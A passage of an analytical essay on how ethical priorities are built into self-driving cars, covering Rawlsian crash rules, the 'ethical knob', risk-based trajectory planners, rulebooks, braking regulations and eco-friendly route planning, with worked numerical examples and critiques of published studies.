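*How to Build and Rawlsian Algorithm for Self-Driving Cars* (Philosophical Disquisitions, 2017) gives a worked example. A car with one passenger comes upon four pedestrians. If it brakes, it will still hit all four, and each will have a 5% chance of survival. If it swerves into a wall, the passenger will have a 1% chance. In either case, everyone else has a 99% chance. The car chooses the option that gives the worst-off person the better chance of survival, so it brakes. On average, braking kills 3.81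 people, whereas swerving would kill 1.03. If the 5% and the 1% changed places, the car would swerve. A difference of four percentage points in the worst-off person's chance of survival therefore outweighs nearly three extra deaths.

Leben replies that any moral rule will have counterintuitive results if a machine follows it consistently, and that people who really didn't know who they would be might prefer maximin. The first reply is true but doesn't help much in choosing between rules, since some results are much harder to accept than others. Philosophical Disquisitions also discusses a perverse incentive, which is that people might gain by neglecting their own protection because the algorithm favours whoever has the worst odds. This is probably not a serious problem, because such dilemmas are rare and precautions are useful in every other kind of crash. Another objection is that survival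 is not all that matters, and that the car should perhaps favour the young, who have more years to lose. Leben says the algorithm could include life-years, but the car would then need personal data about everyone in its path.

Contissa and colleagues criticise Leben's rule with a case in which no passenger is at risk. If the car goes straight, it will kill one pedestrian with probability 0.9. If it swerves, it will endanger three passers-by, each of whom will die with probability 0.6. The expected number of deaths is 0.9 if it goes straight and 1.8 if it swerves, so a car that minimises expected deaths goes straight. Leben's car swerves, because the highest risk anyone faces is then 0.6 instead of 0.9. It would still swerve if there were thirty passers-by, each with a 0.6 chance of dying.

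Their objection uses Rawls's own device, in which you are one of these four people but do not know which. If the car goes straight, your chance of dying is 0.9/4 = 0.225. If it swerves, your chance is 1.8/4 = 0.45, though they print 0.5. Swerving still doubles your chance of death, so the correction does not affect their conclusion that a self-interested person would have no reason to agree to swerving.

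A follower of Rawls could answer that the calculation assumes its own conclusion. It treats you as equally likely to be any of the four people and has you minimise your own risk, which necessarily gives the same answer as minimising expected deaths. Rawls did not think that people behind the veil should reason from odds like these. But this defence is less convincing for a car than for a society, because nobody can calculate the odds of being born into each position in a society, whereas Leben's algorithm uses probabilities throughout. It would be strange to know each person's chance of survival to two decimal places but ignore that three of the four are passers-by.

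Contissa and colleagues also argue that people care about whether they die, not how likely their death was beforehand. A passer-by who dies after facing a 0.6 risk is no better off than a pedestrian who dies after facing a 0.9 risk. This is a more basic problem for Leben, because the worst-off person after the crash will usually be dead, whichever way the car goes. If the fates of the three passers-by are independent, the probability that at least one of them dies is 1 − 0.4³, or about 0.94. Swerving is then slightly more likely than going straight to kill somebody, and likely to kill more people. If the three would all live or all die, the probability that anyone dies is only 0.6, and swerving offers the best chance of a crash without deaths. Neither rule distinguishes between these two situations.

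Leben's approach looks better when the harms are certain but differ in severity. Contissa and colleagues suppose that if the car goes straight, one pedestrian will lose the use of both legs, which they score as 0.6 of a death. If it swerves, three passers-by will each lose the use of one leg, scored at 0.3 each. Minimising total harm favours going straight (0.6 against 0.9), while protecting the worst-off person, as Leben proposes, favours swerving. Three lesser injuries are arguably fairer than one much worse one, although Contissa and colleagues call this conclusion "very debatable". The choice between the two rules therefore seems to depend partly on whether the numbers stand for injuries or risks of death. Spreading out injuries is more attractive than spreading out a risk of death when doing so causes more deaths.

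The knob sets how much weight passengers get against everyone else. A car needs a separate rule for combining the risks of different people, so turning the knob would not settle this disagreement.

### A knob that the car sets

If every passenger chose the most selfish setting, the roads could become more dangerous for everyone on foot, including those passengers once they got out. Lecture slides by Contissa, Lagioia and Sartor, also titled *The Ethical Knob*, describe an early simulation of what a population of knob users might do. It had 1,000 cars with random initial settings, each facing a choice between its passenger and a pedestrian. Over 1,000 rounds, the cars adjusted their settings in response to the results. The researchers varied the penalty attached to individual choices, which could stand for a fine, a higher insurance premium or a guilty conscience. The population quickly became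 egoistic when the penalty was low, and became altruistic when it was high.

The direction of this result is hardly surprising, because simulated cars that respond to costs will avoid whatever has a high cost. It would be more useful to know how large the cost has to be, but the slides describe it only as low, medium or high.

Iacca, Lagioia and colleagues (2020), in *A genetic approach to the Ethical Knob*, went further and had the car work out its own knob position. The car would learn from simulated collisions how to compromise between passengers' ethical preferences and social values. Each simulated car had a neural network that took in the details of a crash and produced a value for the knob. A genetic algorithm, a search method modelled on natural selection, started with networks that behaved at random, scored them, and used the best ones to produce the next generation.

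According to *Lesson 5_Ethical_Knob*, a set of lecture notes on the work, the scoring compared each car with the rest of the population. A car was rewarded for swerving when the average car would have gone straight, and punished for going straight when the average car would have swerved. The researchers counted the simulated victims and compared the total with those of cars that always minimised or always maximised deaths. They concluded that suitable rewards and sanctions could lead the population towards socially valuable behaviour.

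This is encouraging, but the people who wrote the scoring formula had already decided what counted as socially valuable. Their formula also gives a car much more credit for swerving in a population of selfish cars than in a considerate one, where swerving is normal. That may be a fair description of how people praise each other, but it is an odd basis for deciding how much a pedestrian's life should count.

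The learned knob also changes what the passenger controls. In the 2017 proposal, the knob's position is the passenger's own judgement, whereas in the later one it is the car's assessment of how much the lives inside and outside matter, according to *Lesson 5_Ethical_Knob*. The passenger's chosen attitude is only one input, along with the number of pedestrians, who the passengers are, and how badly each group might be hurt. The value of x could therefore differ between two crashes even if the passenger and their chosen attitude were the same.

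A learned value is also harder to interpret. If a passenger sets x to 0.6, one passenger's life counts 1.5 times as much as one pedestrian's in every crash. When a network produces 0.6, however, the figure already reflects the number of people and their risks, so it doesn't show the relative value of two lives. The original formula multiplies by the same risks, so using the learned value in it would count them twice.

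Mbrice and colleagues, who tried to teach crash ethics through human feedback, call a fixed reward function "brittle and philosophically contentious". A fixed value of x is contentious, but passengers can find out what it means before they set off, and regulators can limit it. Soltanzadeh and colleagues' definition of an ethics setting requires that a person set the command and that the car not readjust it from experience, so the learned knob position is not an ethics setting. The passenger's chosen attitude could still be one, provided that changing it reliably changes what the car does.

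## How does a car turn a priority into steering and braking?

The ethical knob sets how the car weighs one person's risk against another's, but the car must first estimate those risks. It also has far more than two options. It can brake gently or hard and move over by ten centimetres or a metre, and each combination puts the people nearby at slightly different risk. A risk-based trajectory planner estimates these risks for many possible paths, scores each path, and picks the one with the best score. A priority written into that score affects everyday driving as well as what the car does in a crash.

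### From many paths to one

*An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) describes such a planner, and its code is published. The planner first generates possible paths from the car's current position and speed. If a cyclist is ahead, some paths stay behind the cyclist and others overtake. A neural network predicts each road user's most likely route, along with less likely positions around it. The planner uses this prediction to calculate how likely the car is to hit that person at each moment along each path.

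The planner then estimates how badly a collision would hurt each person. Harm runs from 0, for a collision that injures nobody, to 1, for the greatest possible harm. It depends mainly on the sudden change in speed. If road user A collides with road user B, the change in A's speed is

Δv = m_B / (m_A + m_B) × relative speed,

where m is mass. Suppose a 1,900-kilogram car hits a cyclist who weighs 100 kilograms including the bicycle, at a relative speed of 10 metres per second. The cyclist's speed changes by 9.5 metres per second and the car's by only 0.5. A curve fitted to American crash records converts the change into a probability of at least serious injury, which serves as the harm score. Pedestrians and cyclists have a different curve from people inside vehicles. The calculation ignores age, gender and damage to property.

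As in Li and Okhrin's experiments, the risk to each person is the probability of a collision multiplied by the harm, so a 2% chance of a collision with a harm of 0.5 gives a risk of 0.01. If the risk varies along a path, the planner uses the highest value.

Unlike the knob's formula, this one takes some account of non-fatal injuries. But its score treats a broken thigh bone and a death alike, because both count as at least serious. Geisslinger and colleagues say they deliberately avoided judging whether death is worse than a lifelong disability. This is understandable, but a planner that doesn't rank the two treats them as equal.

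Before scoring the paths, the planner sorts them into four levels, which Geisslinger and colleagues show in a diagram. From lowest to highest, the levels contain paths that are physically impossible, paths that lead to a collision, paths that exceed a maximum acceptable risk, and valid paths. The planner scores only the paths in the highest level that isn't empty and chooses the one with the lowest score. The car drives a small part of that path, then the planner starts again with new predictions, repeating the process many times a second. The maximum acceptable risk has to be above zero because a car that rejected every risk would never set off.

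### Weights, limits and rankings

Engineers can write a priority into this process as a weight, a limit or a ranking, and this choice can change how the car drives even when the moral aim is the same. In an invented example, with risks far higher than in normal driving, a cyclist swerves in front of the car, too close for it to stop, and the planner finds three ways round. Path A stays in the lane and passes close to the cyclist, path B goes partly over the centre line, and path C goes fully into the oncoming lane.

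| Path | Passenger's risk | Cyclist's risk | Score with equal weights | Score with a passenger weight of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.001 | 0.010 | 0.0055 | 0.0028 |
| B | 0.004 | 0.004 | 0.0040 | 0.0040 |
| C | 0.009 | 0.001 | 0.0050 | 0.0074 |

The planner multiplies each person's risk by a weight, as the knob does, and then adds up the results. With equal weights of 0.5, B has the lowest score. With weights of 0.8 for the passenger and 0.2 for the cyclist, A has the lowest score. The planner chooses B at any passenger weight between 0.375 and about 0.67, so a user who raised the weight from 0.4 to 0.6 would see no difference, but raising it from 0.6 to 0.7 would change the choice and multiply the cyclist's risk by two and a half.

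A limit removes options before the scoring starts. If nobody's risk may exceed 0.005, the planner rejects A and C and takes B, whatever weight the user has chosen. Regulators could use a limit like this to leave people some choice without letting them put others in serious danger.

A ranking puts one person's safety strictly above another's and uses the lower-ranked person's safety only to break ties. The planner takes A if the passenger ranks first and C if the cyclist does. Neither ranking leads it to choose B, although B has the lowest total risk. With the passenger ranked first, the planner would take A even if that path were certain to kill the cyclist. *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) describes an earlier planner that ranks road users and reduces their collision risks in that order.

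Two Stanford engineers, Gerdes and Thornton (2016), gave an early account of weights and limits as moral tools in *Implementable Ethics for Autonomous Vehicles*. They matched cost functions to consequentialism, which judges actions by their results, and constraints to deontology, which holds people to duties whatever the results. Their basic cost function penalises the car for straying from its intended path and for steering abruptly, and changing the weights on these two penalties makes the steering tighter or gentler. They thought a similar adjustment could express a vehicle's character. A taxi might put more weight on comfort, and an ambulance might leave a wider margin around pedestrians.

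Gerdes and Thornton did not think weights were enough to prevent collisions. An engineer could penalize hitting a pedestrian a million times as heavily as jerking the wheel, but weights that far apart can make the calculation unstable, and they hide the fact that one aim comes before the other. Gerdes and Thornton preferred a constraint that keeps the car on a collision-free path whenever one exists.

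Constraints cause trouble when the car cannot satisfy all of them. In one of the Stanford group's simulations, an obstacle blocks the lane. A car that may never cross a lane boundary stops behind the obstacle and stays there, blocking the road. The group's solution is a soft constraint, which holds as long as the car can satisfy it and otherwise becomes a very large penalty. The car can then pass on the left if the road is clear, or use the shoulder. The group suggested penalizing violations of most traffic laws rather than forbidding them, since human drivers treat these laws in much the same way. It also suggested that the car give first priority to avoiding pedestrians and cyclists, then other vehicles, then objects. The group returned to the subject in *Incorporating Ethical Considerations Into Automated Vehicle Control* (Thornton, Pan and colleagues, 2017).

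A limit can also act before the planner generates any paths. Some cars have one program that chooses a manoeuvre, such as changing lanes, and another that works out the exact path. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025) describes a system that looks up the traffic rules for the current scene and removes manoeuvres that would break them, such as lane changes for overtaking in a no-passing zone.

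### Rulebooks

Real driving involves many more aims than the safety of two people. In *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019) presented a way to rank them all, which they used on self-driving cars at the company nuTonomy. Each rule in a rulebook is a formula that measures how badly a path breaks it. A speed rule might count the seconds spent above 45 km/h, and a safety rule might measure the kinetic energy that a crash transfers to human bodies. No path is completely forbidden, because the car must still choose one when every option is terrible.

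Under the ranking, path x is at least as good as path y if, for every rule that x breaks more badly than y, there is a higher-ranked rule that y breaks more badly than x. Some rules can share a rank, and others can have no order between them, which leaves the developer free to decide. The company's own code had about 15 rules. Censi and colleagues estimated that covering all the rules in Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, including one against scaring farm animals.

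In one of their experiments, a car is travelling at 9.5 metres per second when two vehicles suddenly appear about 12 metres ahead, one in its own lane and one in the opposite lane, both moving slowly towards it. The researchers limited the car's braking so that it needed nearly 13 metres to stop. When the rulebook treated all collisions equally, the car swerved and hit the vehicle in the opposite lane, because swerving gave it more distance to slow down. The researchers then made it more important to avoid collisions that would be the car's own fault than collisions caused by somebody else. This time the car stayed in its lane and hit the vehicle on the wrong side of the road.

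The second rulebook keeps the car blameless but makes it crash at a higher speed. A manufacturer that expects to pay for its cars' mistakes might well prefer it. Censi and colleagues say that national and global regulations, rather than engineers, should set priorities about safety and liability, after public debate.

A rulebook can also include weights and limits. *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (2026) explains that a weighted score corresponds to giving all the rules the same rank, and that a rule can express a user's preference as well as a legal duty. A limit becomes a top-ranked rule that measures how far a path exceeds the limit.

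This matters when every path exceeds the limit. Suppose a bollard on the centre line rules out path B in the cyclist example, leaving only A and C. Geisslinger and colleagues' planner would drop to the next level and score the remaining paths on risk alone, and it would choose A if the user had set the passenger weight to 0.8. A rulebook would first compare how far each path's worst risk exceeds the limit of 0.005. The excess is 0.005 for A and 0.004 for C, so the rulebook would choose C. Two cars with the same limit and the same user setting could therefore choose different paths, and nobody would notice the difference until an emergency.

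Few people could sensibly rank 200 rules. *ScenicRules* (2026), a set of driving tests built around rulebooks, sorts the rules into groups so users only need to reorder the groups. For an ambulance on duty, for example, they could rank progress above keeping to its own side of the road. *ScenicRules* also includes an algorithm that starts from a default ranking and swaps groups when this brings the ranking closer to people's judgements of recorded paths.

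*Ethical Considerations for a Decision Making System for Autonomous Vehicles* (Millan Blanquel, Veres and Purshouse, 2020) proposes letting the user pick one of six moral theories on the car's screen: utilitarianism, distributive justice, two versions of deontology, altruism or ethical egoism. Each theory ranks the same eight concerns, such as harming as few people as possible, not harming passengers and not harming animals. The utilitarian setting puts the number of people harmed first, and the egoist one puts the passengers first. The choice takes effect only when the car cannot avoid a collision, and only within the law. Under the egoist setting, for instance, the car may not sacrifice two people to save one.

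This might be easier to use than a knob, at least for people who know what distributive justice is. But a ranking of concerns doesn't specify how the car should weigh probabilities, such as a small risk to a passenger against a large risk to a pedestrian. Millan Blanquel and colleagues also say that the car would carry out the manoeuvre that satisfies the most constraints. This could conflict with the ranking, since a manoeuvre could satisfy six minor concerns and violate the most important one. The researchers left testing in simulation for later work.

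### What happened when researchers ran the planners

Geisslinger and colleagues doubted that any single principle would be enough, so their planner combines several. When valid paths exist, the total score adds up risk, discomfort and lost time. When none exists, only risk counts. The risk part is

w_B (average − responsibility) + w_E (inequality) + w_M (worst harm),

where each w is a weight. The average is the mean risk to everyone in the scene, and inequality is the mean difference between pairs of people. The worst harm is the greatest harm that anyone could suffer, however unlikely, which the planner scales down because such harm is rare. Responsibility is a discount on the risk to people who helped to create the danger, such as a pedestrian who runs into the road illegally. Drivers of heavy vehicles always get a small discount, because they bring more danger to the road.

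Principles that each sound reasonable can give odd results when combined. Suppose two paths have the same worst possible harm and no responsibility discount. On one, the passenger has a risk of 0.001 and a cyclist has a risk of 0.005. On the other, both have a risk of 0.006. With equal weights, the unequal path scores 0.003 for average risk and 0.004 for inequality, a total of 0.007. The equal path scores 0.006 for average risk and nothing for inequality. The planner therefore chooses the equal path, although it is more dangerous for both people. Philosophers call this problem levelling down. A smaller weight on inequality would prevent it here, but someone would have to choose that weight.

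The responsibility discount has a more technical problem. Geisslinger and colleagues wanted the planner never to choose a path because it endangers a responsible person for no benefit. But their formula divides the total risk by the number of road users, but not the discount. With five road users, a discount of 0.3 on one person's risk would outweigh that person's one-fifth share of the average, so this part of the score would improve as the person's risk went up. They probably meant to divide both.

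The researchers tested the planner in 2,000 simulated traffic scenarios, some recorded on real roads and some designed to be dangerous. They weighted all the principles equally except responsibility, which they left out because the simulated road users did not react to the car. They compared the planner with a selfish one that accounted for only the car's own risk and a standard one that did not account for risk. Most risks were close to zero, so they looked at the 100 highest values for each group of road users.

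Both planners that accounted for risk reduced it for everyone compared with the standard planner. The ethical and selfish planners exposed the car to about the same risk, but the ethical one exposed other people, especially pedestrians and cyclists, to much less. This fits Li and Okhrin's later finding that a car trained to be considerate can protect others while giving up little or nothing itself.

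But these risks are the planner's own estimates, and a planner designed to minimise them should score well even if they are a poor guide to real injuries. The simulated crashes are a more independent test, and in them the total harm to people outside the car was similar under the ethical and selfish planners. Geisslinger and colleagues attribute the discrepancy to inaccurate risk estimates and the small number of crashes. Both explanations are plausible, but the evidence that the ethical planner prevents injuries is weaker than the evidence that it lowers estimated risk. When the paper appeared in a journal, the researchers had validated the planner only in simulation. The Technical University of Munich (TUM, 2023) said it would next test the software on the road in a research vehicle called EDGAR.

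### Risk from the other driver's seat

A car that overtakes through another driver's blind spot may measure exactly how much room it has, while the other driver doesn't know it is there. Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026) argue in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* that a planner should therefore estimate the risk from each road user's point of view. They criticise Geisslinger and colleagues for calculating all risks from the car's perspective.

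The criticism about uncertainty is fair, because the Munich planner does not model how well others can predict the car. But Tolksdorf and colleagues go too far in saying that the planner also ignores differences in how badly a collision would hurt each side. Its harm formula calculates a much larger change in speed for the cyclist than for the car, and uses a separate injury curve for cyclists.

Their own planner has three modes. The egoistic mode minimises risk from the car's perspective, the altruistic mode minimises it from the perspectives of the other road users, and the collective mode minimises the average of the two. They ran the planner in 683 simulated scenarios, 547 at T-junctions and the rest involving merging or highway driving. They tried low, moderate and high levels of uncertainty because nobody had a good model of what other drivers expect a self-driving car to do.

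Compared with the egoistic mode, the collective mode increased the car's own risk by 7.5% to 8.7% and reduced the risk to every other road user by 8.4% to 22.3%. In one T-junction scenario, the egoistic car turned before another vehicle reached the junction, while the collective car stopped and let it pass. In a merging scenario, the collective car took a narrow gap when the other drivers could predict its movements well, and waited for a larger one when they couldn't. At the T-junctions, the collective car still travelled about 52 metres on average, within about 1% of the egoistic car's distance.

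The altruistic mode did worst overall. It put the car at much greater risk without consistently making others much safer than the collective mode did. When uncertainty was high, the altruistic car covered only 46 metres at the T-junctions, and on average it was closer to the nearest vehicle than the egoistic car was, perhaps because it spent longer waiting while others drove past. A user who chose the altruistic mode out of kindness might therefore achieve less than one who chose the collective mode.

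These percentages compare modes of the same planner. Tolksdorf and colleagues did not run the Munich planner alongside it, so the experiment can't show which of the two is better. Predictable driving is meant to give other drivers time to react. The experiment can't test this either, because the simulated vehicles kept to their recorded or scripted movements whatever the car did.

### Can a car know enough, soon enough?

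All these planners depend on the car's estimates, and sceptics doubt that they will ever be good enough to decide who gets hurt. Hölzer (2025), in *Enter Technico*, makes this case from an engineer's perspective. Hölzer works on the ethics of automated driving at Mercedes-Benz, but wrote the article as a doctoral researcher in Hamburg. Sensors have more trouble detecting small people, such as children, and training data may contain too few examples of some groups. According to Hölzer, current systems cannot reliably recognise age or gender, and cannot always tell how many people are present. Swerving adds uncertainty, because other drivers may react unpredictably and a car that leaves the road may roll over or lose its grip.

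Hölzer concludes that the car should brake in its lane by default. R157, a United Nations regulation for level 3 lane-keeping systems, already favours braking. It permits an evasive manoeuvre only if the manoeuvre is at least as safe as braking for the passengers and other road users, doesn't cause a collision with anyone else, and doesn't force a vehicle in the next lane to brake unmanageably hard.

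Hölzer gives no error rates, but the planner experiments provide some evidence about errors. Tolksdorf and colleagues used the same prediction network as Geisslinger and colleagues, and found that it often predicted physically impossible movements with too much confidence, particularly for the first moments ahead, which matter most in a crash. When a prediction exceeded an acceleration limit, they replaced it with the assumption that the vehicle would keep its speed and rate of turn. Geisslinger and colleagues' risk figures also cover only uncertainty about where detected road users will go, so they leave out the possibility that the sensors have missed somebody.

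The Munich formula estimates injuries from the masses, speeds and angle of a collision, but two people hit at the same speed can have very different injuries. Gerdes and Thornton noted in 2016 that sensors might miss a person's posture or which way they are facing, and they questioned the value of detailed injury calculations when the car can't reliably identify what is in front of it. Better estimates could also create perverse incentives. They cite an example from the researcher Noah Goodall, in which a car hits a motorcyclist with a helmet instead of one without, because the rider with the helmet is more likely to survive. Their own collision rules need only broad categories such as "pedestrian" and "vehicle".

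As with the knob, errors matter most when the decision is close. In the cyclist example, a car with equal weights would switch from B to C if the passenger's risk on C were 0.006 instead of 0.009. Random errors of this size would make some decisions wrong in each direction. A consistent error is worse. A car that always halves its estimate of the risk to children in effect gives them half the weight of adults, even if the setting weights them equally.

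Calculation speed seems to be a smaller obstacle. In Censi and colleagues' crash experiment, the car had a little over a second before impact if it didn't brake. Alpamayo-R1, with its 99-millisecond cycle, could plan about eleven times in that period. But Censi and colleagues gave their planner the positions of the other vehicles. A real car would need part of that second to identify what had appeared in front of it, and its tyres would limit how sharply it could brake or steer in the time left.

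The objection is therefore strong against settings that make fine distinctions in the last second before a crash. But that doesn't mean a car can do without a priority, because braking in a straight line leaves the danger with whoever is in front of the car. R157 also contains a value judgement about who bears the risk, since it rules out a swerve that would hit one person even if braking would kill five. That may be the right rule for a machine that cannot count people reliably.

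The main reply to the sceptics is that planners distribute risk long before any crash. *Autonomous driving new algorithm distributes risk fairly*, from Munich's Institute for Ethics in Artificial Intelligence (IEAI), points out that routine choices about braking and following distance already determine who is exposed to more risk. The car can also respond to uncertainty before it becomes an emergency. In *Autonomous vehicle motion planning with ethical considerations*, Thornton (2018) developed software that adjusts a car's speed to the estimated probability that a pedestrian will cross, and tested it in real time on a car on a closed road.

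Small shifts in risk add up across a fleet, even if no single ride would look like a moral dilemma. Suppose a setting moved a one-in-a-million risk of serious injury from the passenger to a cyclist once per ride. A service the size of Waymo's, with 500,000 rides a week, would seriously injure about one more cyclist and one fewer passenger every two weeks.

A car can't measure a one-in-a-million risk on a single ride. Often it doesn't need to, because slowing down and leaving more room make a cyclist safer whatever the exact figure. But the size of the risks matters when protecting the cyclist means moving closer to oncoming traffic. A fleet that passes thousands of cyclists a day can at least compare its predictions with what the cyclists did, and correct the planner before its mistakes hurt many people.

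## How can route choice and everyday driving be set?

A route planner scores options in much the same way as a trajectory planner, but it compares whole journeys instead of the next few seconds of driving. The software represents a city as junctions joined by stretches of road. Each stretch has a score, such as the number of minutes it takes to drive, and the software searches for the route to the destination with the lowest total. A setting such as "keep emissions low" changes the scores, so the software may choose a different route.

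*Vehicular Communication and Mobility Sustainability* (2019) describes eco-routing as rating each stretch of road by the fuel that the car burns there. A car can burn more fuel on the fastest route than on a slower one, for example if it keeps speeding up and slowing down. The best route also depends on the type of car, so two cars with the same setting and destination may take different roads. Google's guide for software developers, *Get an eco-friendly route*, explains that diesel cars have their greatest advantage on highways, whereas hybrid and electric cars do relatively well on hills and in stop-and-go traffic, where they recover energy from braking.

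### Minutes per kilogram

Few people would accept an hour's detour to save a gram of carbon dioxide, so a low-emission setting must also consider travel time. One way is to ask how many minutes the user would give up to save a kilogram of CO2. The planner multiplies each route's emissions by this number, w, and adds the result to the travel time.

In an invented example, route A takes 20 minutes and emits 3.0 kg of CO2, while route B takes 25 minutes and emits 2.2 kg. Their scores are

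route A: 20 + 3.0w

route B: 25 + 2.2w.

Route B takes five minutes longer and saves 0.8 kg, so it wins if w is more than 5/0.8, or 6.25 minutes per kilogram.

Another way to write the setting is "lowest emissions, at most 10% slower than the fastest route". This allows only 22 minutes, so it excludes route B however much the user cares about the climate, even though it sounds like a reasonable version of the same wish. The difference is stranger if there is also a route C, which takes 22 minutes and emits 2.9 kg.

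| Route | Minutes | CO2 (kg) | Score if w = 5 | Score if w = 10 | "Lowest emissions, at most 10% slower" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 3.0 | 35 | 50 | Allowed |
| B | 25 | 2.2 | 36 | 47 | Excluded |
| C | 22 | 2.9 | 36.5 | 51 | Chosen |

The 10% rule selects route C, which adds two minutes to the trip and saves 0.1 kg of CO2, or 20 minutes per kilogram. Anyone willing to spend that much time per kilogram would prefer route B, which adds less than a third as much time for each kilogram saved. No value of w would lead the planner to choose C.

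The form of the command therefore matters as much as the value behind it. A percentage limit also treats short and long trips differently, since 10% is two minutes on a 20-minute trip and twelve minutes on a two-hour trip, although a kilogram of CO2 does the same damage on both. The limit's one clear advantage is that users can tell in advance how late it might make them, whereas most people don't know what their w is.

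Google Maps seems to use something like a limit. Google's *Making AI helpful for everyone, including the planet* says the app recommends a slower route if it offers "meaningful" savings with "only a small increase in driving time", but puts no number on either phrase. Its illustration shows a 14-minute eco-friendly route next to a 12-minute alternative. The eco-friendly route is about 17% slower, so the 10% rule would have rejected it. Google decides how much emissions count, but users can turn eco-friendly routing off, and Google says the app then gives them the fastest route.

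### How much low-emission routing saves

Google estimates that fuel-efficient routing avoided more than 3 million tonnes of greenhouse gas emissions in 2025. For 2024 it estimated 2.7 million tonnes, with drivers using the feature on 500 million trips a month (Maguire, *New Maps updates to help you get around Europe more sustainably*). The 2024 figures work out to roughly 0.45 kg per trip, about half the saving in the invented example.

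Figures for Brazil suggest a much smaller effect. Google's *Driving a Sustainable Future* (2025) reports that 45 million people there took a fuel-efficient route in September 2025, saving 2.1 million litres of fuel and about 4,000 tonnes of emissions. That is 47 millilitres of fuel (about three tablespoons) and 0.09 kg of emissions per person for the month. Oddly, the average Brazilian user saved only a fifth as much in a month as the worldwide figures imply for a single trip. The two estimates may count different trips, so neither is a safe guide to the typical saving.

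Fuel-efficient routes also seem to add little time. *A Holistic Approach for Equity-aware Carbon Reduction of Ridesharing Platforms* (2024) compared the shortest, fastest and most fuel-efficient routes for ridesharing trips. The fuel-efficient route added less than 2.5% to travel time, though it did not always save much fuel. If this is typical, a 10% limit would rarely exclude the greenest route, and the problem in the invented example would be uncommon.

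Google calculates fuel savings by comparing the predicted fuel use on the route a driver took with that on the fastest route. This is a sensible way to estimate one driver's savings, but it is less reliable for millions of drivers because they affect each other's traffic.

Cornacchia, Pedreschi and colleagues (2024), in *The traffic concentration effects of urban navigation services*, simulated the morning rush hour in Florence, Milan and Rome. They used real route recommendations from Google Maps, Bing Maps, Mapbox and three versions of TomTom, one of them eco-routing, and varied the share of drivers who followed a service from none to all. The remaining drivers took roughly the fastest route, with random deviations to account for people's imperfect knowledge of the roads.

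In heavy traffic, emissions fell when some drivers followed a navigation service's routes, but the benefit usually faded or disappeared once more than 60% to 80% of drivers did. Results varied a lot between cities. When everyone in Milan used Google Maps or one of the TomTom services, emissions fell by 19% to 22%. When everyone in Rome used Bing Maps, emissions were 9.1% higher than when nobody used a navigation service.

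The likely reason is that each service looks for the best route for one car, so it sends many cars down the same roads. At full adoption, the number of road stretches in use fell by 4% to 14%, depending on the city and the service. Cornacchia and colleagues stress that eco-routing followed the same general pattern as the other services. However, it performed better in Rome, where its benefit peaked at 70% adoption, and it was not among the four services that ended up increasing emissions there.

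The simulation may exaggerate the harm at high adoption. The researchers requested routes based on typical traffic, so the services could not respond to jams that the simulated cars caused. A real service with live traffic data could send some drivers another way, but it would still need to coordinate its users to get the lowest total emissions, and an individual's "lowest emissions" setting does not do this.

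### Who else pays for the route?

A route that suits the passengers can bring noise, fumes and danger to people who live along it. In the Italian simulations, emissions shifted towards major roads. Highways and other high-capacity roads made up about 6% of the network, but as adoption rose from zero to 100%, their share of emissions rose from 18% to 36% in Florence, from 10% to 26% in Milan and from 26% to 34% in Rome. This probably helps people who live on quiet streets and harms those who live on main roads.

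Other studies that Cornacchia and colleagues cite found that navigation services moved traffic from highways to local streets and parks, or exposed more people to nitrogen oxides. A low-emission setting could do the same. *Vehicular Communication and Mobility Sustainability* cites an experiment in which cars used significantly less fuel by taking slower, shorter routes on ordinary main roads. Such a route is better for the climate than the highway, but it brings more traffic to the people who live along it.

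Settings for safety and scenery can also shift burdens onto other people. *A survey on the impacts of recommender systems* (2024) describes simulations of both in San Francisco, New York, London and Manila. Scenic routes were more complicated to drive, which might increase the risk of accidents. "Safe" routes, which avoided areas with more accidents or crime, were also somewhat more complicated and moved traffic into other areas. A passenger who asks for the safest route may therefore be asking the car to avoid crime, even if that adds traffic to other people's neighborhoods.

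A route planner can take residents into account by adding a time penalty for each kilometre of residential street. Suppose a shortcut saves three minutes but uses a kilometre of residential street. If the penalty is four minutes per kilometre, the car stays on the main road. However, users have little reason to choose a high penalty, because it makes their own trips slower for the benefit of residents.

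There is a reasonable case for letting the user take the shortcut anyway, since the street is public and human drivers don't need the residents' permission to use it. The time saved also matters. If 500 cars each save three minutes, they save 25 hours in total every morning. But a driver who discovers a shortcut adds one car to the street, whereas a popular setting may add hundreds. The setting then works like a traffic policy, and residents should have some say in it. A passenger's preference for speed seems a good enough reason to use an open street, but not to override a limit that the city has set to protect its residents.

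Cities already set such limits by creating low-traffic and low-emission zones. Google Maps shows alerts that help drivers check whether their vehicle may enter, and in 2025 Google planned to extend the alerts to more than 1,000 zones across Europe, according to Maguire. A self-driving car could treat the zones as closed roads when it plans a route and let the user choose among the remaining routes.

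### Yielding, following and the solid line

Once the car is on its route, it has to decide when to give way, how closely to follow and when to overtake. *Never Mind the Trolley* (Himmelreich, 2018) gives the example of a pedestrian crossing that the car cannot see clearly. A human driver slows down by feel, taking account of the neighbourhood, the time of day and whether another car is close behind, but software needs a more exact instruction than "drive considerately".

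Developers could train the car on human driving, but it might then learn bad habits. Himmelreich cites evidence that drivers discriminate by age, race and income when deciding whether to yield to pedestrians. But if the car always gives way, pedestrians may learn that they can step out in front of it whenever they like.

For *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (2025), Suryana, Calvert and colleagues interviewed 18 experts on automated vehicles, 12 from universities and 6 from industry, about which considerations should guide these choices. The researchers started from the theory of meaningful human control, which requires an automated system to respond to the reasons of the people concerned. They sorted the experts' answers into 13 categories, including safety, obeying the law, fairness, efficiency, comfort, local custom and the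 environment.

These reasons often conflict. One expert wanted cars to adapt to local customs about who gives way. Another wanted them to obey the law at roundabouts even where human drivers ignore it, but to exceed the speed limit when keeping to it would be more dangerous. A third wanted cars to leave more room when their view is blocked or a pedestrian might appear, while a fourth warned that needless stops disrupt traffic and frustrate other drivers. One expert also pointed out that a car could not move at all if it had to avoid every risk.

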